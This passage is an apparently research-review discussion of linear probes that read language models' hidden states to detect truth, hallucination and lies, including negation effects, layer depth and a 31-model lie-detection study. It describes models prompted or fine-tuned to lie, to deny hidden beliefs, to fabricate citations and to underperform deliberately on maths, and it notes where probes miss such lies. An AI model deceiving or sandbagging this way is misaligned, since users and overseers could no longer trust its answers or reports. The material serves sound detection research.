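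Attention passes information to each token from the tokens before it, and the weight on each link sets how much passes. Luo and colleagues first estimated how much each link from the core question tokens mattered to the probe. They multiplied the link's weight by the rate at which the probe's loss changed with that weight. These estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. The probe apparently relied on the question for some answers and hardly at all for others.

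They tested this with attention knockout. For a probe on layer 15, for example, they set attention from later tokens to the core question tokens to zero in layers 1 to 15. The text stayed the same, but information from "South Carolina" and "capital" could no longer reach "Columbia" in those layers. They called an example question-anchored if the probe's prediction flipped and answer-anchored if it did not. The probe's probabilities changed a lot in the first group and hardly at all in the second. This difference is partly true by definition, because the examples were grouped by whether the prediction flipped. But blocking randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect, so the core tokens do carry information that matters to the probe's prediction.

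Token patching is a more independent test. Luo and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with the subject of another question. If "South Carolina" becomes "Texas", for example, the answer "Columbia" is wrong. A probe that compares the answer with the question should then change its prediction, and predictions changed much more often in the question-anchored group. Replacing random tokens changed the prediction less often, so general disruption of the text does not explain the result.

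In a third test, they deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored examples and stayed almost the same for the others. The signal in the second group must therefore come from the answer's own text. It could still be factual rather than stylistic, because an answer can restate the fact in question. In the example, the text after "Columbia" mentions the South Carolina State House, and a probe at the end of the reply could use that.

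Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known people and places. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe depends on information from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't. The grouping allows a simpler explanation, however. If cutting off the question makes the probe classify any answer as wrong, only answers it had classified as correct would flip. The "question-anchored" group would then consist mostly of those answers, which would be more accurate and concern more familiar subjects. This would also explain why Luo and colleagues could predict group membership from the unaltered hidden states, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.93. Their token patching results are less open to this objection because they used only correct answers for that test.

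The distinction also has some practical value. Luo and colleagues trained one probe on each group and weighted their outputs by the predicted group. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, this raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75. Combining two ordinary probes in the same way gave 0.71. Adjusting how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question, based on the predicted group, gave 0.79.

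### A plain probe and a shift in the mean

Lee and colleagues found that none of twelve more complex detectors outperformed a linear probe at telling factual texts from hallucinated ones. They ran the comparison because, if several signals reach the answer, a more complex detector might combine them better. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks that supply both kinds of text. The linear probe, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, reached an average AUROC of 0.952. Some of the alternatives tracked changes across layers, and some first reduced the data to a few dimensions. A neural network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of the linear probe's AUROC in every combination of model and benchmark.

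They then asked how much of the signal lies along the difference between the two class means, the direction used by the difference-of-means probe:

| What the classifier may use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The difference between the means only | 0.834 |
| That direction and four others | 0.891 |
| All dimensions, without the penalty | 0.928 |
| All dimensions, with the penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except the difference between the means | 0.499 |

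Any linear probe would give a result similar to the one in the last row, so that row doesn't prove that the signal is one-dimensional. In the toy example from the first section, the means differed by (3,0). Removing that direction leaves only the second number, which is 1 or 3 for both true and false statements. Once the difference between the means is removed, every linear score has the same average in both classes, however many dimensions helped to separate them before.

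The first row is better evidence. One direction gives an AUROC 0.334 above guessing, which is 78% of the unpenalised probe's 0.428. The remaining gap could exist without a second kind of truth signal, because unrelated variation can blur the scores along the mean difference, and a tilted boundary corrects for this, as in the toy example. When Lee and colleagues estimated this variation with a method suited to many dimensions, the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap to 0.952. Text length explains little, since it alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61.

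These numbers come from texts that the models read rather than wrote. In a small follow-up, Lee and colleagues applied the direction to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the original one. A mean shift may well dominate in generated answers too, but it would be a different shift. A probe's success on supplied hallucinations is weak evidence that it can detect a model's own.

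### Transfer between tasks

Changing the task causes similar trouble even when all the answers are the model's own. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this overstates the evidence for a general truth signal because they subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1. A probe that ranked answers backwards and scored 0.3 was therefore counted as 0.7. Someone using the probe on a new task would not know in advance whether to reverse its scores.

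Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUROC of the lowest-logit detector, which needs no training, from that of each transferred probe. Few of the probes beat this baseline. Most of those that did were transferred between tasks that call on similar skills, either among three sets of factual questions or among three tests of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several skill-specific signals rather than a universal one. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the directions from their three benchmarks were nearly at right angles.

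The subtraction removes the main reason for assuming that the transferred probes read anything more general than the model's confidence, since the logits could account for the same level of success. It does not show that the probes were reading confidence, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes.

### Do hidden states contain knowledge that the output lacks?

Orgad and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model sometimes encodes the right answer internally but still writes a wrong one. Researchers call this hidden knowledge. One way to measure it is to score several answers to the same question, once from the hidden states and once from the output probabilities, and compare the AUROCs. If the hidden states give the higher AUROC, they contain information about correctness that the output probabilities don't.

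To look for such cases, Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question by sampling tokens according to their probabilities, then kept the answer their probe rated most likely to be correct. On trivia, Winobias and arithmetic, the chosen answers were more accurate than the model's usual answers. Because all 30 answers followed the same question, a probe that detected only the question's difficulty could not have helped, so at least part of the signal must concern the answer itself.

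The gains were largest on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or where no answer was clearly the most common, reaching 30 to 40 points in some groups. This breakdown exaggerates the effect, so the gains over all questions are fairer evidence. When at least half of the 30 sampled answers repeat the same mistake, the most common answer is wrong by definition, and even choosing one at random would sometimes be right.

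In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report larger gaps with a simpler method. They computed a difference-of-means direction from the right and wrong options of 50 multiple-choice questions, then answered new questions by picking the option furthest along it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 48% to 80%. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of five models from 29–40% to 72–81%.

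The baseline picks the option whose words have the highest average log-probability after the question. This is a poor measure of what a model can tell a user, because a model may give a low probability to a particular phrasing of the right answer and still choose it when shown all four options. The direction from TruthfulQA may also reflect how correct answers in that dataset are typically worded, since the direction from science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points in the three smaller models.

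The advantage disappeared with freely written answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the science direction to choose one. The chosen answer was correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's most probable answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%. They attribute the lost advantage to the difference in format between short options and full sentences. This is plausible, since Orgad and colleagues succeeded with a probe trained on freely written answers.

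Both studies also give the probe an advantage by training it on labeled answers while using the output probabilities as they are. If the output contains the same information in a form that needs reweighting, the probe can score higher even though the hidden states contain nothing extra. A fairer test would first train a detector on everything available from the output, then measure how much adding hidden states improves it.

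*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports such a test for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to a baseline that combined several kinds of output-side information raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The second task left little room for improvement because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about hidden knowledge than the multiple-choice results.

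Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. Detectors based on the output could not recover the rest, and how much remained depended on the model's architecture and training. Hidden states therefore seem to carry some information about correctness beyond output confidence, but directly comparing a trained probe with an untrained confidence score overstates how much.

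The extra information may also be weakest for the errors that matter most. Orgad and colleagues used their 30 samples to sort questions by the model's behavior, then trained probes to recognize each type. Across the four models, probes recognized questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. This gap is what one would expect if hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, as Cheang and colleagues argue.

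## Where in the network the signal appears, and in how many dimensions

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is a simple test of whether a probe detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied this test to probes modeled on those of Azaria and Mitchell. They trained small neural networks on hidden states from layers 52, 56 and 60 of the 60-layer LLaMA 30B, using only affirmative statements. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data, but 37–41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

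About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might detect a property such as "true and contains no negation". Such a probe would call every negated statement false, so it would also score about 50%. A probe that scores 37% must mislabel most negated statements.

Retraining with the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies added to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only slightly, to 53–60%. Contrast-consistent search did no better, scoring 50–57% on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. At two of the three layers, its probes had learned only which sentence contained the negation.

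### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions instead of one. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average state for statements of that topic and polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. These two vectors are the ones that bring the formula closest to the observed states.

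| Statement | τ | p | τp | Shift from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τp is the truth value the sentence would have without its "not". So t_P encodes whether Paris is in France, and only t_G encodes whether the sentence is true with the "not" included.

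A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements learns the difference between the first two rows, which is 2(t_G + t_P). The corresponding difference for negated statements is 2(t_G − t_P). Leaving out the constant factors, the probe scores true negated statements above false ones by

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe therefore works on negations if t_G is longer than t_P, swaps true and false if t_P is longer, and performs at chance if they are equally long.

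For example, let t_G be (1,0) and t_P be (0,2). True and false affirmative statements lie at (1,2) and (−1,−2), so a probe trained on them has direction (1,2). This probe misclassifies both negated statements, since the true one lies at (1,−2) and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while the false one lies at (−1,2) and scores +3. If the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average true state is (1,0) and the average false state is (−1,0). The probe's direction is then (1,0), which classifies all four statements correctly.

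If a share q of the training statements is negated, the probe's direction becomes t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 3% and about 93% of t_P would have remained. The formula is only a rough guide here because their probes were not linear, but it probably explains why adding the negated statements helped so little.

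Bürger and colleagues tested the formula on topics they left out of the fit. At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, whereas t_P misclassified nearly all the negated ones. They found the same structure in the base version of that model, in LLaMA 2 13B and in Gemma 7B.

Whether two dimensions are enough is less certain. Bürger and colleagues averaged the states for true statements and for false statements in each dataset, then found the main directions in which these averages vary. With affirmative and negated statements together, two directions explained more than 60% of the variance and roughly matched t_G and t_P. Adding sentences with "and" or "or" did not produce a significant third direction. But these averages covered only six topics, and the remaining variance wasn't all noise, since a linear probe could still separate true from false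 statements about cities with both directions removed. The two dimensions seem to be the ones the six topics share, and a probe trained on one topic can use additional ones.

The general direction also helped detect lies. In short role-play scenarios, such as one about an estate agent with a termite problem to hide, Llama 3 8B produced 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest replies. A detector built on t_G classified 95% of them correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In most of these scenarios the model lied whenever it had an incentive to, so the detector could have been responding to the incentive rather than to the lie. The model was honest despite an incentive only six times. The detector classified about 90% of those replies correctly, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

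### From association to truth, layer by layer

Bürger and colleagues used the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart, which in Llama 3 8B was layer 12 of 32. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple statements about cities separate other true and false statements of this kind almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions is close to 0, so they rank nearly every true negated statement below the false ones. By the middle layers, the probes handle negations well.

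The two directions' shares of the truth-related variance also change across layers. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 of it and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, they explain about 0.33 each. By layer 16, t_G explains more and t_P's share is falling.

These shares fit the condition derived above. If the two directions are at right angles, each share is proportional to the direction's squared length. At layer 7, t_P is about twice as long as t_G, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements should reverse true and false on negated ones. At layer 12, the lengths are equal, so the probe should be close to chance on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false negated statements overlap along the affirmative direction at that layer.

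Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing that happens to be under way at layer 12. They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading because a set of purely affirmative statements has no differences in polarity for a probe to learn. The early layers seem to represent whether Paris and France go together, and later layers seem to combine this with the word "not". A probe that detected only how often two names occur together would reverse on negations in the same way.

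### Does the second direction always fade?

If this account is right, information about "not" should reach the words it applies to fairly early. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) supports this. It reports that, in phrases of the form "not Y", attention moves a representation of "not" to the position of Y in the early and middle layers, and that later layers play little role in negation.

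The second direction should also fade in other models, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Gemma 7B, Bürger and colleagues found both directions at layer 16 of 28, 57% of the way through the network. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. At the same relative depth in Llama 3.1 8B, t_G was already the stronger direction. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes partly reversed even at the last layer of LLaMA 30B, long after any mid-network transition should have ended.

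Post-training may account for some of this disagreement. LLaMA 30B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are base models, trained only to predict text, whereas Poulis and colleagues used only models further trained to follow instructions. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers. Post-training can therefore change how a model answers when a statement is negated, but this doesn't establish that it changes the direction a probe learns from affirmative statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

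The association probably comes before the negation in models generally, but the depth at which the change happens differs between models, and some base models may never complete it. The second dimension seems to be temporary in Llama 3.1 8B, but establishing this for other models would require testing them at several layers.

### Counting, arithmetic and requests for a verdict

The nine tasks that Poulis and colleagues used show that depth also depends on what the model has to work out:

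| Group | What the statements involve | Where Llama 3.1 8B separates true from false |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | One fact, a negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Counting | How many of 2, 5 or 6 cities are in a given country or countries | Like recall for 2 cities; late and imperfectly for 5 or 6 |
| Arithmetic | Equations with one, two or three operations | Late, and clearly only for one operation |

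A model can solve the two-city version without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. Adding a third city removes this shortcut, and the probe's AUROC drops from about 1.0 to about 0.8. For one-operation arithmetic, the AUROC is only about 0.65 at layer 12, but the probe works well by layer 25.

At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city statements reached only 0.57 on the five-city ones, although one trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three operations. Transfer from arithmetic to recall was sometimes much better, and the probe trained on one operation averaged an AUROC of 0.96. Simple sums and simple facts therefore seem to share some truth signal.

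Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do the harder tasks. If Llama can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading the equation, a probe can't read from its hidden states whether the equation is correct. Vicidomini warns that measuring a model's internal geometry on a task it cannot perform yields noise, which is easily mistaken for a complex representation. The weak results on three-step arithmetic are therefore poor evidence about how models represent the truth of statements they have worked out. The failed transfer between counting tasks is better evidence, because the five-city probe's higher score shows that the hidden states contained some of the information. But the harder statements are also longer, which could affect the probe.

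Asking the model for a verdict also changed the probe's direction. In one condition, the prompt began with "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:". For recall tasks, the directions learned from these prompts were almost at right angles to those learned from bare statements, while different instructions produced similar directions. But when Poulis and colleagues kept the question and dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. The direction therefore seems to change only when the model is about to reply. A probe at that point may be detecting the coming "yes" or "no", which would fit what Jang and colleagues found when they reversed the question.

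A control prompt that replaced the question with "Green table running bright" but kept "Answer:" also moved the direction, though less, and did not improve transfer between tasks. With real questions, the average AUROC of probes trained on two-operation arithmetic rose to 0.96 on recall tasks, where transfer from bare statements had been weak. This may be because a request for a verdict calls for the same kind of reply to a sum as to a fact, which gives the probe a shared signal to detect.

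### How deep the best lie probes are

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, looked for the depth at which deception is easiest to detect in six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and told it to argue for either a right or a wrong option. A linear probe on the last token of the argument then predicted whether the option was right or wrong. Accuracy was about 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and declined slightly after that.

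This is deeper than most of the best layers for truth probes:

| Source | Label | Models | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues | Truth | LLaMA 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B | 35%, 38%, 57% |
| Vicidomini | Truth | 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters | 36–63% |
| Boxo and colleagues | Deception | Six models from the Qwen 2.5 family | About 67% |

The gap may have nothing to do with lying. The truth probes read the end of one short sentence, while the deception probe read the end of a whole argument, and the peak tends to be deeper for more complex material. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), for instance, the best layer in Llama 3.1 8B was two layers deeper for a mixed set that included sentences with "and" and "or" than for simple sentences. Boxo and colleagues also concede that arguing for a wrong option on request may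 not be true deception.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* tested whether two-thirds is a good depth for lies in general. It compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, but did not test the layers in between. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic regression probe trained on other lies, and for one trained and tested within the same dataset:

| Kind of lie | Other lies, 20% | Other lies, 66% | Same dataset, 20% | Same dataset, 66% |
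|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two kinds of lie and worse for the third, where the score fell from 0.64 to 0.31. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probe still detected a signal at the deeper layer but ranked the answers backwards. The last two columns come from an easier test, in which the probe reads the model's state after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and is trained on examples of the same kind of lie. Depth made little difference in this test. Depth mainly affected whether a direction learned from one kind of lie worked on another. Similarly, the affirmative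 probe in Llama 3.1 8B was nearly perfect on its own data many layers before it worked on negations.

Polarity does not explain these reversals. A probe designed to separate truth from polarity, following Bürger and colleagues, averaged an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

### Why some counts of deception directions are so high

Boxo and colleagues also estimated how many directions carry information about deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They needed about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 for two of the larger models. Lee and colleagues needed to remove only one direction to reduce hallucination detection to chance.

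The methods differ enough to explain much of this contrast. Lee and colleagues removed the difference between the class means, which makes any linear probe ineffective. Boxo and colleagues removed the direction found by logistic regression, which can leave much of that difference in place.

In the toy example from the first section, logistic regression finds the direction (1,−1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two numbers. The sums are 4 and 8 for the true statements and 1 and 5 for the false ones, so the true statement still scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.75 after the first removal, even though truth moves the states in a single direction. With thousands of dimensions, many such rounds are possible. The count of nearly 100 is thus compatible with honest and deceptive arguments differing mostly along one direction, but it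 does not show that they do.

### What a peak in the middle layers can mean

A peak is the layer where a given probe, reading a given token, best predicts its label. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds peaks in the middle layers for all its models and datasets. When scores are almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, however, the best layer may be only slightly better than the others. The peak also depends on the measure used, and Poulis and colleagues found that the one Bürger and colleagues had used to choose a layer peaks at different layers for different tasks.

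The model could compute whether a statement is true at an earlier layer or token than the peak, and the peak doesn't show where the model uses the result. The information may also remain after the signal declines. Vicidomini examined the two parts of each layer, attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Attention carried the stronger truth signal at the peak, and one layer later the feed-forward network tended to push states the opposite way along the truth axis. Removing that push made the signal easier to read again in 17 of 18 tests.

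Hallucination probes also work best in the middle to later layers, but this is weak evidence that they read the same signal as lie probes. By the middle of the network, a model has combined the words of a sentence and is not yet mainly preparing to predict the next token, so many properties of the sentence should be easy to read there. Two probes can work well at the same layer and use unrelated directions, as the probes for bare statements and for requests for a verdict did. To compare hallucination and lie probes properly, researchers would have to train both on the same tokens of the same model and test each on the other's data at every layer.

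## Lie detection across 31 models of different sizes

When researchers report that a truth signal gets stronger in larger models, they may mean that probes become more accurate, that the signal becomes more linear, or that it becomes more general. Suppose a linear probe's AUROC is 0.70 in a small model and 0.90 in a large one. If a neural network trained on the same hidden states also goes from 0.70 to 0.90, the signal has become easier to read but no more linear. If the network already scored 0.90 in the small model, the information was there in a form the linear probe could not fully use, and the signal has become more linear. Neither comparison tests generality, which requires trying the probe on other topics or kinds of lie.

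In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published the broadest study of lie detection and model size, covering 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It focuses mainly on accuracy, whereas Marks and Tegmark's comparison of three LLaMA-2 models focused mainly on generality.

### How the four detectors work

The lies are the false answers that models were prompted to give to trivia questions, as described in the first section. Two of the four detectors are probes on hidden states.

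The Apollo probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its training data are factual sentences that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. Each sentence has its last five words cut off, and the probe trains on the last five tokens that remain. The cut usually removes the part that would make the sentence true or false, so the two classes differ mainly in the instruction. A reply's score is the probe's average output over all the reply's tokens, excluding any written reasoning.

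The follow-up probe, Did-You-Lie, learns from the model's own lies. System prompts instruct the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. A user asks which country a famous city is in, and then asks "did you lie in the last message?" Cooney and colleagues train the probe on the hidden state at the model's "yes" or "no" answer, and discard cases where an honest model falsely confesses.

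In this training data, "yes" always follows a lie, while "no" can follow a lie or an honest answer. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting the word "yes". Half of the lying prompts in the test set tell the model to keep up the lie when challenged. If the model always followed those instructions and confessed in the other cases, this shortcut would catch half the lies and pass every honest answer, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The probe's median balanced accuracy across the models was about 0.82, so it probably detects something more than the word "yes", but perhaps not much more.

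The other two detectors don't use hidden states. One is a classifier trained on how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" on each of 50 unrelated questions asked after its answer. The other is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reply and any written reasoning but not the system prompt. On a scale of 0 to 10, it rates its confidence that the model lied, and 8 or more counts as a detection.

Cooney and colleagues chose the best layer and type of classifier separately for each model, using questions and prompts that were not in the test set. The classifiers included a difference-of-means probe, logistic regression and a small neural network. This tests each model with a layer and classifier that suit it, but the results can't show whether the signal becomes more linear in larger models, since the best classifier may be linear for one model and a neural network for another.

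### Capability is not the same as size

Cooney and colleagues compared detection performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's scores on several benchmarks, rather than with parameter count. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the models come in the same order on both measures and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four detectors and was statistically significant for all of them.

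The 0.71 correlation is for the judge, which doesn't use hidden states. The results for individual models imply correlations of about 0.52 for the Apollo probe and 0.54 for the follow-up probe. The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemma 3 models, which are near the bottom of the index and don't write out their reasoning before replying. Its correlation may be high partly because newer models give it more to read.

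A few of the models show how far capability and size can come apart:

| Model | Parameters | Capability index | Apollo probe | Follow-up probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 billion | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4 billion | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27 billion | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
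| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The two 4-billion-parameter models differ by 0.25 on the Apollo probe. Because they are the same size, the difference must come from how Alibaba built and trained the newer one. Kimi K2.6 has the highest index, and the probes work about as well on it as on Llama 3.3 70B, which has one of the lowest.

Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences, and the trend within families is uneven. In the four Gemma 4 models, from smallest to largest, the Apollo probe's score rises steadily (0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95), while the follow-up probe's score rises and then falls (0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68). In Qwen 3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the Apollo probe scores 0.64, 0.74, 0.87 and 0.74.

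More capable models answer more questions correctly, and the test keeps only the questions each model gets right, so a strong model's set contains more obscure facts than a weak model's. Stronger models presumably also follow the lying prompts more reliably, which would make an instruction to deceive easier to detect even if they represented truth no better.

### A correction to an earlier result

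Balanced accuracy depends on both the probe and the cut-off. For all detectors except the judge, Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off so that the detector flagged 1% of a model's replies to ordinary instructions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also aimed for a 1% false positive rate, and reported that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies from Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found that the released code set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies. It should have averaged the scores within each reply first, because the probe flags whole replies. Correcting the cut-off lowered the share of lies caught on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

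Pooling tokens across replies can make the cut-off too low because long replies contribute more tokens than short ones. Suppose 98 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two others have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only about 0.1% of the tokens score above 0, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0. A cut-off just above 0 flags both short replies, or 2% of all replies, which is twice the intended 1%.

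The correction weakens the claim about how many lies a monitor would catch in use. It doesn't affect the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

A lie that a model is prompted to tell may differ from one it has learned to tell in training. Lies learned in training are hard to test, because a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of existing models trained to say false things and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

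They therefore fine-tuned two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to mention a hidden behavior in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One version reasons that the user is female and then tells her it has no information about her gender. Others invent citations in answers about AI safety, or make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. The two models and seven behaviors gave 14 combinations, one of which did not lie consistently enough to use.

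To make the training data, the researchers gave the original model a system prompt describing the behavior and collected its answers to about 2,000 questions. A second model made small edits to the answers. The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then trained on the rest without the system prompt.

A model trained on such texts might only learn to write that kind of reasoning, so the belief was also tested indirectly. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should use "contente", not "content", when translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French. Across tasks like this, Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. A score of 100% is not expected, because many of the tasks can be done without using the belief.

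The detectors did much worse on these models, even though Cooney and colleagues trained the probes afresh on each one. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

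Cooney and colleagues' conclusion that the follow-up probe keeps the most signal holds for balanced accuracy but not for AUROC, which is the same for the follow-up and Apollo probes. The Apollo probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Its balanced accuracy is close to chance because a cut-off based on ordinary replies does not suit these models.

The table also understates the fall for the follow-up probe. The starting value of 0.81 seems to be a median over all the models in the study, but this probe had scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models that were fine-tuned.

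A further test suggests that the two probes fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B, without fine-tuning, a system prompt telling it to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused its later drop in accuracy.

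The judge did best on the trained lies, with a median of 0.82. It had an advantage there because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning reveals the lie.

Better training data may recover much of the probes' lost performance. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and report that they are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes weak. In one test, two fine-tuned models give the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. The denial is a lie for one model and true for the other, so a monitor that reads only the replies could not tell them apart. A probe that combines activations from six layers and many tokens distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Most of its training data were statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation,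 so it is unlikely that the probe had just learned to recognize the two models. The study changed both the data and the type of probe, though, so better data alone might not improve the simple linear probes of Cooney and colleagues as much.

### Size with less else changing

*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* (Nordby, Pais and Parrack, 2026) did measure model size by parameter count. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters, AUROC rose by about 5% for every tenfold increase in size, with a correlation of 0.81. The total increase over that range is about 13%, which is less than the gap between the two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models above, although that gap is in balanced accuracy, not AUROC.

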